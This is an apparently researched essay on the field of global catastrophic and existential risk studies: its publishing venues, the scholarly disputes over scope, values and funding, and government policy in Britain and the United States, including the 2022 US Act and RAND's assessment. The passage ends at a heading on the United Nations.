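The Cambridge centre held its first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016, with a day each on AI, the environment and bioengineering, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2016* (2016). *Futures* then published 14 papers, many of them first presented at the conference, in a special issue that was the closest thing to a journal issue for the whole field. The subjects included super-eruptions, chemical weapons, criminal prosecutions after disasters and city planning in South Korea. In their introduction,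 *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh said they wanted to broaden the research and connect it with other kinds of expertise.

The special issue put these papers side by side, but the authors still drew on separate literatures. Jehn and colleagues discuss five of the papers in five different clusters:

- a classification of catastrophic risks, under Foundations
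- the collapse of ecosystems, under Climate change
- research on reflecting sunlight, under Governance
- ways to prevent super-eruptions, under Global resilience and food security
- ethics in a large brain research project, under Reasoning and risk

This also means that Jehn and colleagues can't be quite right to say that only the Foundations cluster uses *Futures*. They may mean that it is a leading journal only in that cluster.

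Edited books have remained important since *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. Researchers at the Cambridge centre have edited two that are free online, *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) and *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). The anthology reprints the TERRA paper by Shackelford and colleagues, among others. A book can introduce new readers to a scattered literature, but bibliographic coupling often fails to place the book.

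Some researchers write reports for readers outside universities. For example, Sundaram and Mani wrote *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a review of the subject, with help from staff at the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies around the world. Such a report can reach officials who don't read academic journals like *Futures*.

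Other work appears only online, especially on the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Kirchner and colleagues, cited by Jehn's team, gathered AI research from many sources and found only a small fraction of it in academic publications. A forum post can get useful criticism within hours, and its author doesn't have to convince an editor that the topic is respectable. But scholarly search engines miss it, people outside the community rarely see it, and it counts for little in an application for a university job. Jehn and colleagues want more of this work in journals or on preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review. Preprints would make the research easier to find without delaying it much.

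### Would a journal help?

Jehn and colleagues recommend more conferences and possibly a journal that is free for both authors and readers. They are unsure about the journal because the field may be too small for one, or its researchers may do better to publish in other fields' journals.

The field's size is probably not the main obstacle to starting a journal. If the field produces 150 documents a year, a journal that attracted one in five would have 30 papers, enough for a small quarterly. It would help people whose work falls between disciplines and give newcomers an obvious place to start reading.

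Finding independent reviewers would be harder, because the field is so small that an editor would often have to send a manuscript to the authors' friends or past collaborators. Agronomists at an agricultural journal would be better able to test a study of crops after a super-eruption, and they might then use it.

A specialist journal could also isolate the field further. Its name would attract people who already call their subject global catastrophic risk, and most nuclear specialists don't. If the best papers on nuclear winter moved there from climate journals, climate scientists would be less likely to come across them.

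Jehn and colleagues suggest regular assessments of catastrophic risk research, similar to those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Climate researchers publish in many journals, and the IPCC brings in experts to assess the whole literature at regular intervals. A similar report on catastrophic risk could draw on a nuclear physicist and a crop scientist without either having to change journals or vocabulary, and it would cover the work that a search for two phrases misses.

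The comparison with the IPCC has limits, because the IPCC has government backing and an enormous literature on one connected problem. An assessment of catastrophic risk would have to compare threats that have plenty of data with threats that have never occurred. TERRA's volunteers also could not agree on which papers were relevant. A first assessment would be more manageable if it addressed one question that several hazards share, such as how to feed people after a loss of sunlight.

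Researchers in disaster risk reduction, who work on preparing for events such as floods and earthquakes, have built their links in a more practical way, through regular conferences with disaster managers, common frameworks and close work with national agencies. The Cambridge conferences have moved in this direction. CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2022* lists a speaker from the UN's disaster office, and CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024) lists Mami Mizutori, a former head of that office, as the keynote speaker. The organisers chose governance as the focus for 2026, according to *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*, an announcement by C2D3, a Cambridge data science centre.

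More conferences of this kind seem a better use of money than a journal, particularly if some take place outside Britain and the United States. They would let a flood planner or a nuclear analyst take part without changing where they publish. But meetings alone may not change much. In 2018 Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh called for closer ties with disaster researchers, but seven years later Jehn and colleagues still found the field partly isolated. If the newer contacts lead to joint research, the two groups should begin to cite the same works. Anyone can check this by repeating the bibliographic coupling analysis in a few years.

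## Deciding what the field should study: disputes over scope, values and method

TERRA's volunteers could not agree on which papers were about existential risk, and researchers also disagree about what they should study. Bostrom defined the subject by the future humanity might lose, so anyone who wanted a different future had a reason to object. Other critics thought studying dangers one at a time was a poor way to understand them. By 2022 both objections had been published, along with a complaint that researchers were afraid to raise them because of who funded the field.

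### Three waves

Beard and Torres sort the research up to 2020 into three waves.

| Wave | What counts as an existential risk | Why prevent it | How to study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist, from 2002 | An event that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential | So that vast numbers of posthumans can live better lives than ours | Trace each cause to its effect; use arguments such as the doomsday argument |
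| Effective altruist, from about 2009 | An event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value | To do the most good, counting future people equally | Estimate probabilities and expected value; rank causes by importance, tractability and neglect |
| Systems, with early work from 2014 | No agreed definition; often a global catastrophe, a collapse or extinction | Several moral views, with more attention to present dangers | Study how hazards combine with weaknesses in society; work with other disciplines |

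The transhumanist wave based its case on the very large number of people who might live in the future. In 2003 Bostrom supposed that our supercluster has 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people, which gives 10^23 people a century. Computers that simulated human minds could raise the figure to 10^38. But the technologies that might make such a future possible, such as gene editing and superintelligent machines, were also among the main dangers. Researchers who wanted that future therefore usually asked how to develop these technologies safely rather than whether to develop them at all.

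Effective altruists kept the concern for future people but did not have to be transhumanists. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed the definition based on expected value, to deal with cases such as a world dictatorship that eventually falls. If the dictatorship has a 90% chance of lasting for ever when it takes power, humanity loses most of the expected value of its future on that day, even if the regime later collapses and people recover. Under Bostrom's definition, no existential catastrophe would have occurred, because the regime collapsed.

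This wave also made researchers more willing to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, because they treated probability as a degree of belief. Beard (2020) reviewed the methods for these estimates and found merits in each. But people in the field still often cited figures from poor versions of these methods when better ones existed.

Expected value reasoning also causes problems when the stakes are enormous. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for your wallet. If you think there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, the offer is worth an expected 1,000 happy days, and you should apparently hand over the wallet. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is wrong and, if so, where.

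The systems wave grew partly because the field had begun to attract earth scientists, disaster researchers and public policy specialists. In an early example from 2014, Seth Baum and the earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh combined research on catastrophic risk with research on planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which environmental change becomes dangerous. They asked how much change human societies could absorb without lasting damage.

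Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not separate groups of people and did not replace one another. Their examples support this. Their account of the systems wave includes a scheme by Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg that divides the work into preventing a catastrophe, responding to it and surviving its worst effects. Cotton-Barratt had also co-written the definition that marks the effective altruist wave, and he and Sandberg both worked at Bostrom's institute.

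The authors also place themselves in the systems wave, and some of the work they describe is their own or that of close colleagues. They say that both the systems wave and effective altruist longtermism offer valuable insights, but they ultimately side with the systems wave. The three waves are a useful guide to the field's ideas, provided readers don't use them to classify people.

### One eruption, two methods

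Suppose a large volcano erupts and famine follows. A researcher working in Carl Sagan's tradition would trace the steps from the particles that block sunlight to the failed harvests, and look for one that could be prevented. Beard and Torres call this the etiological approach, because it classifies risks by their causes. It has worked well for asteroids, which astronomers can find and track years ahead. But nobody yet knows how to stop a large eruption, and these steps leave out much of what determines how many people die.

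In 2018 Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who studied disaster law and policy in Copenhagen, adapted a different scheme from disaster research. They separated the hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it. In this case the hazard is the eruption, the vulnerability is a farming system that can fail worldwide, and the exposure that connects them is the loss of sunlight.

Some invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose the world normally eats 100 units of grain a year and the eruption cuts the harvest to 80.

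- With 25 units in store, nobody needs to go hungry that year.
- With only 8 in store, the world has 88 units. If everyone shares equally, each person eats 12% less.
- With 8 in store and a ban on exports, countries with 60% of the world's people keep their usual 60 units. The other 40% of people have 28 units instead of 40, a cut of 30%.

The eruption is the same each time. Someone who studied only the volcano would miss the grain stores and the export ban, which are the parts governments can change.

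Shahar Avin and five colleagues at the Cambridge centre published a related scheme in the same year. For any catastrophe, they identify the critical system that fails, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. Here the food supply fails, the air carries the particles across the globe, and governments worsen the shortage by hoarding grain. A plan to feed people without much sunlight would therefore also help after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war.

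The choice of method also affects which events researchers take seriously. Ord's discussion of volcanoes in *The Precipice* concentrates on supervolcanoes, but Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that smaller eruptions could be catastrophic if they set off failures in fragile infrastructure. They make a similar point about spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, which might seem safe by itself. If a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had been preventing would arrive very quickly.

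Cremer and Kemp admit that this sort of assessment is harder to do but say it is more accurate. There is no record of global catastrophes on which to test that claim. Avin's group lists seven levels of critical system, from the physical conditions for life up to food and security. Researchers can use such a list to notice what they have overlooked, but a funder can't use it to decide whether grain stores or asteroid telescopes would save more lives. That decision still requires estimates of how likely each disaster is and what each remedy would achieve. The older method may be enough for an asteroid large enough to kill nearly everyone, since hardly any change in society would make people safe from it.

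### "Sexy" and "unsexy" risks

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who also works in philosophy and public policy, argued that researchers were choosing the wrong subjects as well as the wrong methods. Most studied what she called "sexy" risks. These fit neatly within an existing discipline, strike suddenly and are closely connected with technology, which flatters people's ideas about human ingenuity. The "unsexy" risks cut across disciplines, build up slowly and come from ordinary behaviour such as having children and earning a living. Her examples include soil erosion, overfishing, freshwater shortages and overpopulation.

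The categories are a little untidy, since asteroid impacts count as "sexy" although technology does not cause them. Kuhlemann also campaigns on population, so she had an interest in seeing it on the list. But her point about slow damage fits the eruption well. If farmers had spent decades wearing out their soil, the world might have had 8 units of grain in store instead of 25, and studying volcanoes would not have explained the difference.

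She also disagreed with Bostrom about why extinction would be bad, emphasising the harm to the people who would suffer and die where he had emphasised the loss of everything that might have come later. She saw no great moral difference between a catastrophe that kills everyone and one that kills most people, so she thought the field had no reason to neglect the second.

Beard and Torres describe another way to rank the dangers, by how many people and generations they affect, how soon they will arrive and whether humanity can avoid facing them. Climate change ranks high on all three. Effective altruists had often ranked it below AI because it was less neglected. The newer criteria leave out neglect, so they are a better guide to what humanity as a whole should do than to where one more researcher would be most useful. They also depend on forecasts, and a danger that seems remote can become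 urgent within a few years.

### The case against the "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp posted their paper online on 28 December 2021, when Cremer was at Bostrom's institute and Kemp was at the Cambridge centre. They criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should create as much well-being as possible, including by adding happy people) and a strong form of longtermism. This approach covers most of Beard and Torres's first two waves.

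Few people hold these views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, the wider group to which utilitarians belong. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 who responded were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be right, but they argue that nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, so it is dangerous to use one uncommon theory to decide which risks everybody should run.

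What counts as an existential risk can depend heavily on the theory behind the definition. Cremer and Kemp say that under Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years but made no major technological progress, just as it would be if humanity went extinct in a nuclear war next year.

Ord tried to avoid the problem by leaving open what humanity's potential is. He proposed that we first make ourselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't know what threatens our potential until we have some idea of what it is. That is a good objection to parts of Ord's definition, such as permanent stagnation or a bad form of government, because people disagree about which futures are bad. The objection is weaker for extinction, as Cremer and Kemp concede, since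 most people would want to avoid extinction whatever else they value.

Cremer and Kemp also feared that talk of extinction would be used to excuse extreme measures. In 2019 Bostrom considered what might protect a world in which anyone could easily build a weapon of mass destruction. One possibility was for everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send in the police. He published this in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, though a sympathetic reader could take it as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp point out that governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergency. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

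Bostrom and Ord preferred to speed up protective technologies and slow down risky ones, a policy known as differential technological development. Cremer and Kemp would rather consider stopping some dangerous technologies altogether. They doubt that anyone can predict years ahead which inventions will be safe, and they see no reason to think that differential development would be easier than a ban. They cite as a precedent the 1976 treaty against using changes to the environment as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed military research on the weather. The treaty shows that bans are not always hopeless, but not that one would work on a technology from which companies expect large profits.

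The paper ends with four recommendations:

- Study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of extinction and of humanity's long-term future.
- State the moral and factual assumptions behind each analysis.
- Adopt methods of risk assessment from climate science and disaster research.
- Bring in people with different backgrounds and beliefs, and let ordinary citizens deliberate on proposed policies before governments adopt them.

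The first three would improve most research with few drawbacks, but the fourth is much more ambitious. Cremer and Kemp argue that voters are unlikely to accept risks that could kill a large share of them, and that varied groups often solve problems better than uniform groups of experts. But several of the countries that built nuclear weapons were democracies, and future generations, who have a great deal to lose from extinction, can't take part in a citizens' assembly.

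### Did funding discourage dissent?

The paper attracted more attention because of how its authors said colleagues had treated them. Cremer wrote in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. By her account, more than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and the published text was version 28. She said many reviewers were helpful but others tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars, she said, had told the pair privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their grants.

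Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She reported no case of anyone losing a grant, and one reader asked whether the threat was real or imagined.

Several funders replied in the discussion. A commenter who signed himself Will, apparently William MacAskill, offered to help find money for serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another, named Nick, said he would not hold such a paper against its authors or their institutions when making funding decisions. A third commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders had not spoken for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds said it was interested in funding critiques.

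These replies are good evidence that the funders did not want to be seen punishing critics, and they probably did not intend to punish them. But the fear may still have been justified. One anonymous commenter in the discussion believed that open disagreement would probably ruin their chances of being hired or funded by effective altruist organisations. Cremer wanted stronger safeguards than promises, including protection for whistle-blowers, published reasons for funding decisions and the break-up of large funding bodies.

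Another commenter argued that funders should be free to turn down bad research but that they may be quick to find fault with work they disagree with. Having more funders would help, because a researcher rejected by several independent donors would have less reason to suspect that one person's dislike was to blame.

### What readers disputed

Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that there was no techno-utopian approach, or that it did not dominate the field. They answered that the approach was an ideal type, like "capitalism", which no real example fits exactly. As evidence of its influence, they noted that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while the 2018 paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas had 24.

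That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Bostrom's papers had been out much longer. They had 19 and 8 years to collect citations and averaged about 39 per paper per year. The 2018 paper had about three years and averaged 8 a year. Bostrom's papers were therefore cited roughly five times as often a year, rather than 44 times. They were still far more influential, though some of the people who cited them may have disagreed with them.

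Readers also disagreed about what the paper recommended. One said that it argued for degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of the economy. Another pointed out that it never mentioned economic growth. A third agreed that it didn't, but thought the degrowth reading was reasonable, partly because Cremer and Kemp had questioned whether a future without industry would be so terrible. This reader replied that such a future could mean nearly half of all children dying young. Cremer and Kemp had meant that the answer depends on a person's values, but the reader had a point, because they did not say how a society without industry would keep its children alive.

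A reader called Rubi complained that the paper ignored the arguments for differential technological development, although some of its 20 reviewers must have known them. A reply on the authors' behalf said that the paper listed open questions, and that the policy had too little peer-reviewed research behind it to be a cornerstone of the field. This only partly answers the complaint, because a paper that calls a policy's advantages unclear should at least describe the advantages that supporters see in it. Rubi and others also thought the paper covered too much ground. According to the same reply, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had called a draft polemical and advised the authors to narrow it to one topic and compare the approach with its alternatives.

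### Seven questions

Six months later three researchers tried to set out the disagreements more calmly. Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard wrote *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), which the Cambridge centre published in June. They asked:

1. How can researchers choose which risks to prioritise?
2. Why should extreme technological risks come before other global problems, and what harm might the field itself do?
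3. What are the different ways to study and manage these risks?
4. How can the field be scientifically coherent?
5. How should it try to influence the world?
6. How diverse is it, and how would greater diversity help?
7. How can its members best think and talk about all this as the field grows?

The authors deliberately gave no final answers and tried to explain why reasonable people might differ. Maas had helped write the 2018 scheme for hazards and vulnerabilities, and Beard belonged to the systems wave, so they were not neutral. But a defender of longtermism could accept all seven questions as fair, while few would have called the term "techno-utopian" fair. By asking the second question, the authors also committed themselves to considering whether warnings about catastrophe can do damage, which researchers in any field might prefer to leave to their critics.

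### The attack on the field's origins

Émile Torres went much further than Cremer and Kemp. In *Against Longtermism*, a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres argued that people who put humanity's potential above everything else could come to see the suffering of people alive today as minor. Torres also highlighted a passage in Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, a founding text of longtermism. Beckstead had suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country might matter more than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries produce more innovation that could benefit the future.

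Cremer and Kemp note that Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, had warned, like Torres, that such reasoning might seem to justify almost anything that improved humanity's chances. They claim only that others could misuse the theory, not that most longtermists want to do terrible things. A longtermist can answer that the theory is about which goals matter, and that ordinary moral rules still limit how we pursue them. Anyone who accepts such rules can give this answer, but a strict utilitarian has to rely on the claim that breaking them usually turns out badly.

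In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres argued that seven movements overlap and descend from the eugenics of the early twentieth century. The acronym covers transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argued that these movements have driven the effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. They wanted engineers to build systems for specific tasks instead, because those are easier to test for safety.

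The links between the founders are real, as the Extropians mailing list and Bostrom's racist 1996 email to it show. The claim of descent is weaker as a criticism of the whole field, because nuclear analysts and volcanologists did not get their subjects from Huxley, and an idea with a shameful history can still be correct.

Other parts of the field's history are just as troubling. In their chapter, Beard and Torres describe H. G. Wells, who wrote early essays on human extinction, as a noted eugenicist. They also find racial prejudice and colonial interests in two influential environmental books from 1948 that warned of soil erosion and overpopulation. Those origins are a good reason to read the old arguments carefully, but soil erosion is still a real problem.

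The history matters most where it has shaped ideas that researchers still use, such as Bostrom's definition of existential risk. But someone who does not think it would be a catastrophe if humanity never became posthuman can replace that definition and still study pandemics.

### Preventing catastrophe without longtermism

Someone can accept much of this criticism and still think the work important, because a global catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. Cremer and Kemp themselves say there is a strong case for concern about extinction under many different moral theories. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering it could cause, rather than because it would prevent billions of people from being born.

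In 2023 Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley used cost-benefit reasoning to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, whether or not they accept longtermism. To illustrate this kind of reasoning, suppose a British programme costs £100 million and reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 68 million people in the country by one in 100,000. It would save 680 lives in expectation, at about £147,000 each. Governments commonly spend more than that to prevent a single death on the roads. But it is difficult to know whether a real programme would reduce the risk by one in 100,000, or at all.

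Longtermism still makes a large difference to which catastrophes should take priority. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, a disaster that kills everybody is about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of them, because it kills another 80 million. If we also count Sagan's 500 trillion future people, and assume that the survivors of the smaller disaster would recover, extinction is about 63,000 times worse.

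A funder who cares only about the present can therefore support work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI, but has little reason to favour a danger just because it might kill everyone rather than 99% of people. This argument rebuts the charge that the whole field depends on a strange philosophy, but it doesn't justify every priority that longtermists chose.

### What changed, and what did not

The field included its critics. In September 2024 Cremer and Kemp republished their paper as the second chapter of the Cambridge centre's *An Anthology of Global Risk*, straight after Beard and Torres's history. Newcomers who start with that book encounter the criticism early. According to the highlights that introduce the chapter, the dominant approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

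Systems research also continued, especially in Cambridge. Kemp and Ben Holt of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies co-wrote *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* with Beard, Cooke and others (2023). It is hard to credit the critique with much of this, because the Cambridge centre had been moving in that direction since at least 2018.

The two Oxford institutes that did most to develop longtermist philosophy have closed, while the Cambridge centre is still open, so the systems approach is now stronger among general research centres than it was in 2021. But the hiring freeze at Bostrom's institute began a year before Cremer and Kemp published, so their paper can't have caused it.

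There is less sign of change in who does the research. In the literature that Jehn and colleagues collected in 2024, most authors were still men, and most worked in a few rich countries. No published figures show whether permanent hiring changed after 2021.

The critics had asked for a broader field with more independent donors, but funding has moved in the other direction. Coefficient Giving still supplied most of the specialist funding for AI safety in 2025, and training programmes such as Chicago's covered fewer risks by 2026. Rapid progress in AI explains much of this, because it persuaded donors that the danger from AI was close.

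The collapse of FTX briefly made reform seem more likely. In February 2023 the podcast Critiques of EA (2023) interviewed Cremer and Kemp about ways to make effective altruism less centralised and more democratic. The episode's notes link to a later forum post, *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, which argued against some of Cremer's proposals. The title is correct, but donors can choose to share control of their money, as Jaan Tallinn partly does through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

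The largest funders still choose grants through their own staff or advisers they appoint. Cremer and Kemp's plan to put the field's policies before ordinary citizens has made little progress. A funder could test the plan cheaply by asking a citizens' assembly to consider one proposal, such as spraying particles to cool the planet, and comparing its conclusions with those of experts.

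## Taking the research to governments

Researchers mostly took the field's proposals to ministers, legislators and international officials, rather than to the ordinary citizens Cremer and Kemp wanted to judge them. The Martin School at Oxford encouraged this outreach to officials. Sandberg recalls that the school expected researchers to answer the question "so what?" by explaining how their work could change the world, and that it would pay for policy outreach if they could.

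Success with governments can mean different things. A minister may mention existential risk in a speech, which is easy and commits nobody to act. A legislature may pass a law that requires a named official to act. A government may also set up an office with staff and a budget, which can keep working after the politicians who created it have left.

It is usually hard to tell who brought about these decisions. Civil servants rarely record whose paper persuaded them, and think tanks have reason to claim credit because they need successes to show their donors. Dates help, because a report can't have caused an earlier decision, and so do documents in which officials name their sources.

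### Britain: from evidence to an office

In early 2021, researchers from Oxford and Cambridge sent evidence to a House of Lords committee studying how Britain assesses and plans for risks. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord told the committee that Covid-19 had exposed weaknesses in the country's planning for extreme risks. He attached costed proposals and a breakdown of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. He had put that chance at one in six in *The Precipice*.

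His main proposal was a system of "three lines of defence". The Future of Humanity Institute's *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021) explains that companies already used this system. In a bank, traders manage the risks they take, a separate risk office watches the traders, and auditors check both. In the government version, departments would manage their own risks, a chief risk officer would oversee them, and an independent body would check the results.

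In June 2021, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) listed actions for the British government to take over the next 12 months. Angus Mercer ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks, especially pandemics and AI. He had been a speechwriter and head of external affairs at Britain's development ministry (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Angus Mercer*). Sam Hilton, another of the 11 authors, had coordinated a cross-party group in Parliament on future generations. The team therefore included people who knew how to write for politicians, a skill few academic philosophers have.

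Their recommendations included more caution about "gain of function" research, in which scientists deliberately make a pathogen more dangerous. They thought the government could make a lot of progress for tens of millions of pounds, and noted that Covid-19 had cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. On those figures, a £50 million programme would pay for itself if it cut the chance of another such loss by one in 6,000. That is a low bar, but the Treasury would have to take such a small reduction largely on trust.

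The government had already adopted some of the language. Its Integrated Review of defence and foreign policy, published in March 2021, referred to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" and promised a national resilience strategy. *Future Proof* came out almost three months later, so it couldn't have prompted either, though its authors may have influenced officials earlier. Ord's own biography in the full report by Ord and Mercer says that he had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, but it doesn't show what officials did with the advice.

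The Lords committee reported in December 2021. According to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, it wanted the government to stop trying to forecast and reduce risks one by one, and instead build general resilience that would help in any emergency. This was closer to the systems research at Cambridge than to the usual ranking of threats. The committee also called for a government chief risk officer, as Ord had. The idea was common in finance, so other witnesses could easily have suggested it too, but this is still the clearest British case of a proposal from the field becoming an official recommendation.

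Researchers continued to press the government while it worked on its strategy. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk answered the call for evidence at length in its *CSER Submission to CvE on UK National Resilience Strategy*. In February 2022 Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a joint case in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*. They listed the expertise at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, where two of them worked, among Britain's advantages.

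In the summer of 2022, the Institute for Government, a think tank outside the field, found much less change after interviewing officials. Departments had struggled to make time for distant risks alongside their daily work, and coordination from the centre of government was weak. Outsiders usually could not tell how well prepared a department was until a crisis came. The resilience strategy, due that spring, had not been published.

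In December 2022 the government finally published a Resilience Framework and created a head of resilience, a less powerful post than the chief risk officer Ord wanted. It also began to assess most accidental and natural risks over five years instead of two. Critics, including the Lords committee, had called two years too short. Officials were planning five years ahead in 2008, so the change partly restored an older practice.

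Britain therefore got a permanent post and a somewhat better method. It also has the AI Security Institute, a much larger office that deals only with AI risk.

### America: a duty without a deadline

In June 2022 US Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill on global catastrophic risk. The report on the bill by their committee, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), cites the Global Challenges Foundation's 2021 annual report as a source for its list of dangers. This citation is better evidence of influence than a think tank's own claim because it comes from the legislators. It shows that they used the field's work to explain the bill, but it may not show that the work gave them the idea.

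The original bill would have required the President to set up an interagency committee within 90 days. The committee would have assessed the risks and then reported on whether the government's plans to keep itself running were good enough. Congress dropped the committee and the report on those plans before passing the Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) have to coordinate the assessment with senior people from 16 groups of agencies. The Act then sets out four steps:

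1. The Secretary reports to Congress on catastrophic and existential risk by 23 December 2023, and every ten years after that.
2. The Secretary adds an annex to every federal interagency operational plan, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe.
3. FEMA tests the strategy in a national exercise within a year of the annex.
4. The Secretary reports on the exercise to Congress within a year of holding it.

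The annex is meant for conditions so severe that few governments plan for them. Planners have to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help.

But the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex. The deadlines for the exercise and the final report each run from the step before, so neither falls due if nobody writes the annex. The Act also gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports, and the Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what the earlier bill would cost federal agencies to carry out. A legal duty lasts longer than a speech, but it can remain law without anyone doing much to fulfill it. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §822* shows that in April 2026 the list of agencies to consult still included the US Agency for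 International Development, which the government had shut down the year before.

### The RAND assessment

Homeland Security and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for the department. RAND announced the result in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* on 31 October 2024, ten months after the Secretary's report to Congress was due.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the six hazards named in the Act. It summarises each hazard's causes, likelihood, consequences and possible remedies, using unclassified work found by searching research databases. The table gives the main findings.

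| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change over ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Probably rising, by an unknown amount | Very little |
| Asteroids and comets | An object 3 km across every 10 million years or so | Steady or falling | Good records of past impacts and present objects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
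| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising | Good for the near term |
| Pandemics | No single figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered ones |
| Supervolcanoes | A super-eruption every 15,000 years or so | Steady | Good on regional effects, limited on global ones |

Congress had asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. Such estimates are fairly easy to produce for individual natural hazards. A super-eruption has a yearly chance of 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.2% over 30 years. The 30-year chance of a 3 km asteroid impact is about 0.0003%. The summary gives no combined figure, and Willis and colleagues explain in one section why they do not focus on probabilities.

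Ord had taken the opposite approach and given Parliament a number for each danger. Without numbers, an official may choose the hazard with the best data. But published estimates for nuclear war differ so widely that any single figure would be hard to defend. The RAND team's caution probably made the assessment easier for a government department to publish but less useful for setting a budget.

They recommended more federal research, more international cooperation, and plans for the risks where there is enough evidence to support planning. On its own, the last recommendation would delay plans for AI and engineered pandemics, the two dangers that most worry many people in the field. But the team also advised governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research can't resolve.

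The assessment drew on the field's literature, including Bostrom and Ord, and its acknowledgements credit Jason Matheny with advice. By 2024 Matheny was chief executive of RAND, the organisation that the government asked for help. He had been the first director of the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy paid to start, one of the best-funded in the field. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, called the report well done and stressed that it did not class climate change as an existential risk.

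### What Washington did with it

The assessment was the first of the four steps. It is not clear whether FEMA has written the annex. A national exercise began in April 2026 to test whether federal, state and private bodies could coordinate a response. An older law already requires FEMA to hold such exercises, so this one is not evidence that anyone was carrying out the 2022 Act. According to Legis1, researchers at the Congressional Research Service found that the government has no formal system for tracking what it learns from such exercises.

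Meanwhile FEMA had lost about 2,000 employees since President Trump took office, NPR's *3 big changes are proposed for FEMA* (2026) reported in February 2026. The draft report of a council he had appointed proposed cutting more than 12,000 posts, half the workforce. The final report in May, described in WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026), recommended giving states more responsibility and raising the damage threshold for federal aid by more than 50%. In September FEMA's administrator redefined "emergency management" in a memorandum on the agency's scope. Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, thought this could upend the agency's work.

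A global catastrophe would pass any threshold for aid, so the higher threshold matters little here. The loss of staff matters more, because staff have to write the annex and run the exercise. The council also wanted to rely more on the states, which conflicts with the 2022 Act's requirement that planners assume the states can't cope.

### The United Nations

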